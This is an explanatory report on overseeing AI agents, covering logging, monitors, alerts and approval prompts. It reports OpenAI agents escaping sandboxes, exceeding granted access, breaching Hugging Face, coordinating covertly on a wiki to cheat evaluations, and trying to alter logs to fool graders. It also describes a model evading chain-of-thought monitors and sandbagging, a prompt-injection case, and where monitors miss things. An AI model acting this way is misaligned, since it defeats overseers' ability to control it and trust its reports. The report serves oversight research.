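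Outside investigators have not checked OpenAI's account of the May sighting or the June decision. OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the May sighting. The June decision falls within those dates, but the investigators were studying the agents rather than the staff.

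Reporters have covered what employees knew about a different message board in more detail. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page.

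Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, the company denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees, which does not fully address the complaint about executives. It also said that the incident resembled other cases of misaligned behaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. It did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity.

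If the employees' account is right, siloed logs had little to do with the public silence. Anyone could read the wiki's pages, and some staff knew what was there. The agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. People who could stop the agents may therefore have received the warning while the company kept it from outsiders. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to one of them, the company refused to answer.

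Regulators may not hear of such events either. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. The Next Web points out that these duties begin once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

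### Other breaches that came to light late

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the agents took over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the network, though they saw no sign that the agents got in. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught this behaviour in May. An OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged.

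OpenAI's August report describes an agent using a Hugging Face user's token on 13 May to look for a missing file. The researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond this. If they are right, either OpenAI's large investigation missed part of what the agents did or its report left it out. The reporting doesn't establish which, so it is unclear whether better access to logs would have helped.

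Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations in tests dating back to April. Axios mentions this disclosure and a similar one by Meta, but does not explain how Anthropic found the breaches. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic may have reviewed its old tests because of what had happened at OpenAI. If so, the records were probably available all along, and the breaches were found late because nobody had searched them. Neither Axios nor Eastland provides evidence for or against this.

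An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. The cause of this delay is just as uncertain. Another team may have held the relevant log for those two months, nobody may have looked at it, or OpenAI's systems may never have recorded the visit in a form that would have stood out. Only the first of these would be a case of siloed logs. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know who discovered the access, what OpenAI had on record in June and who could open it.

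## What have organisations done to join their logs?

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations through a hostname and a storage account that appeared in both. With a trace identifier, engineers don't have to rely on a chance match like this. Large websites were using trace identifiers before AI agents existed, to find out which of their many programs slowed down a page.

### How a shared label works

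At the furniture shop, the harness would create the identifier, a long random number, when the customer's message arrived. It would attach the number to every request it sent to the model provider, the identity system and the order server. Each system would write the number into its log, give its step a second number, and record which step had called it. A reviewer could search for the first number and get every entry about the refund, arranged as a tree. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, specifies how to carry these numbers in the header of a web request, so that software from different makers can pass them on.

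The order server's entry for the mistaken refund might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e…a94b | Which other entries belong to this refund |
| Step | 0b52, called by 9f3d | The cancellation came from the agent's tool call |
| Time | 12:02:05.310 UTC | When it happened, in the same time zone as every other log |
| Agent | refund-agent, copy 17, version 2.3 | Which running copy acted, and which documents should describe it |
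| Credential | token 5518, for this conversation only | Whose authority the agent used |
| Action | cancel order 48210, items: all | The agent asked to cancel the desk as well |
| Approval | record A-903 | Where to find the supervisor's decision |
| Result | success, payment reference P-77120 | Which number to quote to the payment company |

The "called by" number also helps when clocks disagree. Companies normally synchronise their servers' clocks through a time service, but if the warehouse's clock drifts anyway, the reviewer can still see whether the cancellation triggered the refund or the other way round. The payment reference helps when a supplier ignores the shop's trace identifier. The shop can't make the payment company store that identifier, but it can store the payment company's number next to its own.

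If each agent has its own credential and nobody can get in without one, a reviewer can tell which agent acted. When OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken over its package server, it removed their shared login from new research jobs. The rebuilt server still accepted some requests without a login, and agents used these to set up their second message board on 8 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. Logs of those requests would not include even a shared account name.

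The last step is to copy the entries to a central store that the agents cannot edit, because an agent might tamper with its own logs. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders would not detect cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on, and it saw little sign that the models were trying to fool human reviewers.

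A central store is also an attractive target for attackers, because it holds customers' messages, internal addresses and any passwords that were logged by mistake. The agents that attacked OpenAI in July read credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. Companies can reduce the risk by letting most systems add entries but not read them, and by removing passwords before storage. They still have to defend the central store better than the separate logs it replaced.

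### Common formats for agents and for tests

Once the reviewer has found the entries, it helps if each system uses the same name for the same thing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes field names and collection software for logs and traces. Its conventions for generative AI cover the model, the agent, the conversation, the tool called and the amount of text processed. Wang and colleagues describe research tools that use OpenTelemetry to link the workflow, agents, model calls and tool calls of one run by which called which, as in the table above.

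At the end of 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. That year the project renamed the field for the model's supplier from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". A reviewer who searches for only one name will miss logs that use the other.

Software makers adopted the conventions without waiting for a final version. Microsoft's and Google's toolkits for building agents support them, as does the monitoring company Datadog. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also export records of its activity through OpenTelemetry. Support in a product doesn't show how many customers switch it on, or which fields they keep.

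Privacy limits what a standard trace contains. The conventions make the text of prompts, replies and tool arguments optional because it often includes personal data, and Claude Code leaves out users' prompts unless the customer chooses to include them. With these defaults, even after the shop joined its logs, the trace would show that the agent called "cancel order" but probably not that it asked to cancel every item, which is the detail the shop most needs.

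Many companies create a similar gap by keeping only a sample of their traces to save on storage. If the shop keeps one trace in ten at random, about nine in ten complaints will have no trace. Some tracing software waits until a task has finished and keeps every trace with an error, but this rule would miss the desk's cancellation because the order server recorded it as a success.

Researchers who test models have a separate log format. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, writes one log file per evaluation, with the settings, the messages, each call to a model or tool, any approvals, and the scores. METR, which used to maintain its own framework, has moved its tests to Inspect.

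Such a format brings together information that is otherwise scattered. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model provider, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They also want the log to include the grader's input, marking rules and decision, since a faulty grader can give good work a bad score. Three of the paper's authors work at the institute that makes Inspect, so their support for standard formats is unsurprising, but they also cite several public leaderboards that have begun to release logs alongside scores.

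The log file for one evaluation may not show that agents in separate runs are cooperating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were working on separate evaluation tasks and cooperated through a package server. Someone who opened the record of a single run might have seen an agent reading oddly named folders, but would have needed to compare runs or check the server's own log to learn that many agents were doing it.

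### What OpenAI changed after the breach

In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls close attention to agents' logs and traces "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI already had the tools for this but, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), had concentrated its monitors on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

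OpenAI's plan of August 2026 deals largely with monitoring coverage. The company promised the same minimum monitoring across its research environments, covering logins, network traffic and changes to the systems that run its computers. It also made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use.

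Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If these teams can't establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause, even if OpenAI meets both time limits. That would still be much faster than on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping runs.

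OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models need to produce their output, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Because of this expense, a smaller company may well decide to monitor only its riskiest agents, as OpenAI did before July.

In May, a team saw the message board, but the finding went no further. OpenAI's plan addresses this failure with rules about who must act, which more monitoring would not have fixed. OpenAI said it would define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents on separate runs. It would also specify which teams respond and who decides whether to pause a run, isolate a system, tell affected outsiders or approve a restart. Under such a rule, the May team would at least have known that notes between agents were reportable. However, the rules are internal,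 and outsiders can't easily see whether staff follow them.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they fit together. The first layer consists of detectors that need little computing power and look for patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can go back through the available transcripts to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI also sends on a random 5 per cent of what the first layer clears, so an incident that the detectors miss may still be reviewed. Large training runs and internal coding work skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer model.

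The reviewer model checks those runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is still working towards a maximum gap of 30 minutes between checks. Until then, a long turn could delay detection before either of the other two limits starts.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that uses a shared identifier to control research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every job must obtain a unique number from the service and present it with each request for model output, which the service can refuse. OpenAI says it can cut off a job within 35 seconds of deciding to stop it. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. According to The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this block on failure applied at launch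 only to research on the most advanced models, with the rest due to follow within days.

Control Room does more to help people stop a run than to understand one. A job number would help to join logs only if the package server, the network and the security tools also recorded it, but the published descriptions mention only the model's own software. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many alerts were false.

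### Would the new monitors have caught the July breach?

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* later reported that OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity through these monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

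The figures depend on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The replay's figures probably count from the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and got past the network controls. If so, the new monitors may not have paged staff during nearly two days of forbidden internet access. Staff would still have had more than a day to stop the attack.

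OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its investigation, but OpenAI doesn't say that these included the claim about the monitors. The METR and Redwood investigators studied the agents. For now the claim rests on OpenAI's own test, which it ran with hindsight.

A case in September is better evidence because nobody knew the answer beforehand. A model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In May, a team had noticed forbidden internet access, but there is no record of any follow-up. The September case is a single success reported by the company involved, and it is little help in judging what the monitors miss.

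An outside evaluator may soon check OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give METR and three other organisations access to internal models, source code and monitoring systems. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run. The evaluators had not reported findings when OpenAI announced the agreements in November.

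### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Much of this system depends on models writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors which see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than those that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected.

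OpenAI says that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model that leaves less incriminating text would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and says that readers should consider that absence together with the limits of monitoring.

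The model's design may add to the difficulty. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that Astra does part of its reasoning in repeated internal passes that never appear as words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected that the original news report had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited the technique. A log still can't preserve reasoning that the model never put into text. The detectors that inspect internal activity might help, but OpenAI doesn't use them in its largest training runs.

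Work at other laboratories suggests that written reasoning is most trustworthy on tasks too hard for a model to do without it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Google DeepMind researchers found the same year that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. The two results are compatible because using a hint takes little reasoning. OpenAI likewise suspects that Astra's evasion is largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. But these results may not hold for long, because a model that can do more without writing anything down will need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

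### What the EU's logging rules require

Three articles of the AI Act set logging duties for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027. Article 12 requires these systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and significant changes, and the provider and deployer can monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

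Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system, assign its oversight to competent people and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents.

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably controls most of the logs and must keep them. If the employer runs it on its own computers, the duty falls largely on the employer. In a mixed arrangement, each keeps some of the logs. None of the three articles requires them to use a shared identifier or give each other their logs, so both could comply without either being able to reconstruct why the software rejected a particular applicant.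 The employer's own note of who confirmed the rejection may fall outside the duty, because the AI system did not generate it.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the law leaves out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC drew up ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, partly for this purpose, and national bodies were voting on a draft in 2025. European standards bodies planned to adopt the text in support of the Act. Such standards are voluntary, but following one can make compliance easier to prove once the EU formally recognises it. The vendor and the employer would probably still need a contract that says which identifier they share and who may see whose logs.

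## How do dashboards, alerts and approval prompts mislead reviewers?

Even a company that has combined its logs cannot expect reviewers to read them line by line. Instead, reviewers usually see a score on a dashboard, an alert from an automated monitor, or a prompt to approve the agent's next action. All of these leave information out, because a screen that showed everything would be as hard to read as the logs. These omissions can mislead reviewers even when every figure on the screen is correct.

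### Averages that hide failures

Suppose the furniture shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a week, of which 200 are requests to refund one item from a larger order. The agent mishandles all 200 but gets 98.5 per cent of the others right, so the dashboard shows a success rate of 96.5 per cent. Complete failure on one kind of request has lowered the rate by two percentage points, which a supervisor could easily put down to a bad week. A rare but severe failure can affect the rate even less. If the agent sends a stranger the shop's whole customer list in one conversation, the rate falls by 0.01 percentage points.

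Breaking the rate down by type of request would expose the refund problem, but someone has to choose that breakdown. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. IBM's product was wrong about 12 per cent of the time overall, but about 35 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women. Results split only by sex or only by skin type would have understated the error rate for that group.

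Splitting the data into more groups also produces more false leads. Suppose a dashboard tracks 20 independent groups, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual in a week when nothing is wrong. At least one group will look unusual in about 64 per cent of those weeks (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). The shop would do better to list severe events individually than to combine them into a rate.

A score also depends on what analysts count. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* measured how well the model's second version ranks cases with sepsis above cases without it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. That version scored 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital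 stay once, and 0.62 when they counted each prediction. A hospital that displayed only the first figure would overstate how far a nurse could rely on any single prediction.

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, tested a display that breaks an overall result into parts by turning the logs of several cooperating agents into a flowchart. An AI model judges each task's output, and a ring on the chart shows past success rates. Eight participants repaired deliberately flawed workflows using this tool and, for comparison, raw logs with a commercial dashboard. They rated the new tool higher on all four measures, including understanding and helpfulness, and some said it helped them see which agent was at fault. The study did not measure whether they found more errors or found them faster. The rings also depend on the AI judge, and participants sometimes copied its explanations straight into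 their corrections.

### Indicators that show a command instead of its result

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was open. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply because they thought the system was too full. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open.

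The Kemeny Commission notes that the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. But the operators still had no indicator of the valve's actual position. The light was one of several causes, and the commission also blamed poor training and inadequate emergency procedures.

Displays of an agent's work can have the same fault. At the shop, a tick beside "refund lamp" might mean that the bank has the money, that the agent requested the refund, or only that it reported requesting it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

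In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, and found that they rarely watched agents work. When they reviewed the results, several developers relied on the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display with 12 employees of a large technology company. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked the marks to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one.

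When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display, against 271 with the old. But judging from the paper's averages, they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's main drawback was false confidence: when participants missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, against 3.6 with the old display. These differences are rough estimates because there were so few participants.

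The researchers had made the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw. The researchers suspect that such ticks contributed to the false confidence. Ticks based on an independent check, such as looking at what was actually in the cart, might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

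### Too many alerts

The operators at Three Mile Island also faced more than 100 alarms early in the accident, and could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The control room's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

An automated monitor for AI agents can create the same problem even if it is fairly accurate, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

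- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Checking time at five minutes each: 1,009 × 5 minutes ≈ 84 hours

Fewer than one alert in 100 is true, and checking them all would take more than ten people working eight-hour days. A monitor that caught every harmful session would add only one true alert, and the 1,000 false ones would remain. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 11,000.

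A second filter can reduce reviewers' work. Suppose a slower, more thorough monitor rechecks every alert and discards 95 per cent of the false ones, but also 10 per cent of the true ones. Reviewers then have about 58 alerts to check, which takes five hours, but the company misses almost two harmful sessions a day instead of one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real system of this kind, which blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about each flagged action, cut wrong flags to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The table applies these rates to the example above, but only as an illustration, because Anthropic's system judges single actions rather than sessions and its miss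 rates come from just 52 real cases.

| Monitoring | True alerts | False alerts | Checking time | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 84 hours | 1 |
| The same monitor with a second filter | 8.1 | 50 | 5 hours | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's rates, first stage only | 9.3 | 8,500 | 709 hours | 0.7 |
| Anthropic's rates, both stages | 8.3 | 400 | 34 hours | 1.7 |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

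Companies can also rank alerts by severity. If reviewers have ten hours a day, they can check 120 of the 1,009 alerts. Checking in random order, they would find about one of the nine harmful sessions. If ranking puts seven of the nine in the first 120, they find all seven. The other two go unread, perhaps because each looked minor on its own. The shop's mistaken €340 refund would rank low every time, even if it happened to 200 customers a week.

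Neither method finds the harmful session that the monitor never flagged. To find it, the company would also have to sample unflagged sessions, as OpenAI does. In this example, sampling at OpenAI's rate of 5 per cent would add almost 5,000 sessions a day. That is too many for people to check by hand, and the sample would have only a one-in-twenty chance of including the missed session.

Hospitals had this problem with alerts before AI agents existed. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites the same figures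 for missed cases and false alerts as a reason to test the model in more hospitals.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff and beds are short.

The second version ranks patients better, but many of its alerts are still false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92 on the ranking scale, along with a heavy alert burden. The study that compared stays with single predictions counted roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The four-system study recommends that hospitals silence some alerts, which would save time, but silencing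 repeated alerts could hide a patient's later decline.

### When approval becomes a habit

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people see too many alerts, most of them unimportant. Approval prompts can cause it too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic contrasts this figure with the agent's plans, 39 per cent of which users reject. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so developers should be wary of treating it as lasting consent.

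Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

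Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", which it launched in March 2026 and made the default on most individual and team plans in August. An automated check blocks actions it classifies as risky and allows the rest. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In the experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). Testers refused only six that it would have allowed, which would have raised the total to 943.

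This is strong evidence that reviewers who see many prompts miss obvious dangers, but it comes from a company testing its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and owners of real code might look more closely. The automated check also did worse on the 52 real cases, where it missed 17 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

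Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

### Prompts that omit what the reviewer needs

Fewer prompts won't help much if the remaining ones lack the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without prompting them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code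 the script contains.

Sometimes an approval prompt leaves out earlier steps that the reviewer needs to know about. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send the auditor this file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a prompt that shows only these gives the user no reason to refuse.

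Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful. The fullest prompt quoted the user's original restriction, stated the consequence in one sentence and linked to the supporting log entries. It contained the same facts as the chronological log.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
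|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from organising it better is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction in harmful approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two prompts.

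People took twice as long to decide with the redesign as with the short description, and they refused more legitimate requests. These mistaken refusals could be numerous in ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, those using the fullest prompt would refuse about three more harmful requests and about 580 more legitimate ones than those using the short description. In practice, people who seldom see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

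The redesign also needs good logs, because its monitor relies on a record of which files the agent built from which data. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor detected 86 per cent of violations that developed over several steps, but 64 per cent when part of the record was missing. The prompt would therefore be less useful to a company with siloed logs. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the automated check settle clear cases and sending people the doubtful ones with the missing evidence marked, but they have not tested this with users.

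### Automation bias and bad displays

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. The display is at fault if even a careful reviewer with enough time could not have reached the right answer from it, as with the short prompt about "report.csv". If the display showed enough to reach the right answer but the reviewer still accepted the machine's wrong one, automation bias is a more likely explanation, though the reviewer may also have lacked skill or the authority to object.

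In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, one participant asked an agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium, noticed that the agent was not using the official website, and decided to trust it anyway. The participant's decision looks like automation bias, because the necessary information was on the screen. Automation bias may also have been present at Three Mile Island, where an indicator light was misleading but other instruments contradicted it.

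Reviewers can also miss errors for other reasons. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. They often missed the subtle defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A clearer display might help people who misread the evidence, but those who made only generic checks needed to know what to test.

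Earlier research on simpler models found the same mixture. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about charts meant to explain a model's predictions. Many trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 participants across their experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model calculated its price followed its estimates no more closely than those who saw only the result, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. Excessive trust is a less likely explanation, because the extra detail did not make people rely on the model more.

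Automation bias needs a different remedy from a bad display. A company can ask the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the machine's, or make her wait for its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such designs with 199 people and found that the designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that asks its staff which screen they prefer may choose the wrong one.

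## How can people review transcripts that are too long to read?

When an alert or approval prompt leaves a reviewer unsure, she can read the transcript to see what the agent did. This is practical if the agent ran for ten minutes, but an agent that runs for days can produce a transcript that nobody has time to read, and an incident may involve hundreds of such agents.

The three-person METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had too much material to read. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August 2026. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries stored on the package server that the agents had used as a message board. They analysed this material with about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free.

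### How long would it take to read everything?

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI withheld some exact figures, but many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Assume 5 million tokens per transcript, 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

- One transcript: 5 million × 0.75 = 3.75 million words
- Time to read it: 3.75 million ÷ 250 = 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours
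- Time to read 1,300: 1,300 × 250 = 325,000 hours
- At 2,000 working hours a year: about 160 years

The three investigators would have needed more than 50 years each.

The message board was shorter than the transcripts. Most of its entries were fragments of files, but the investigators identified about 63,000 ordinary messages. At 20 seconds each, one person could read them in 350 hours, or about nine working weeks. But the messages were hard to understand without the transcripts. For example, the first one on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because the flaw it had to exploit affected only data that the rest of the program threw away.

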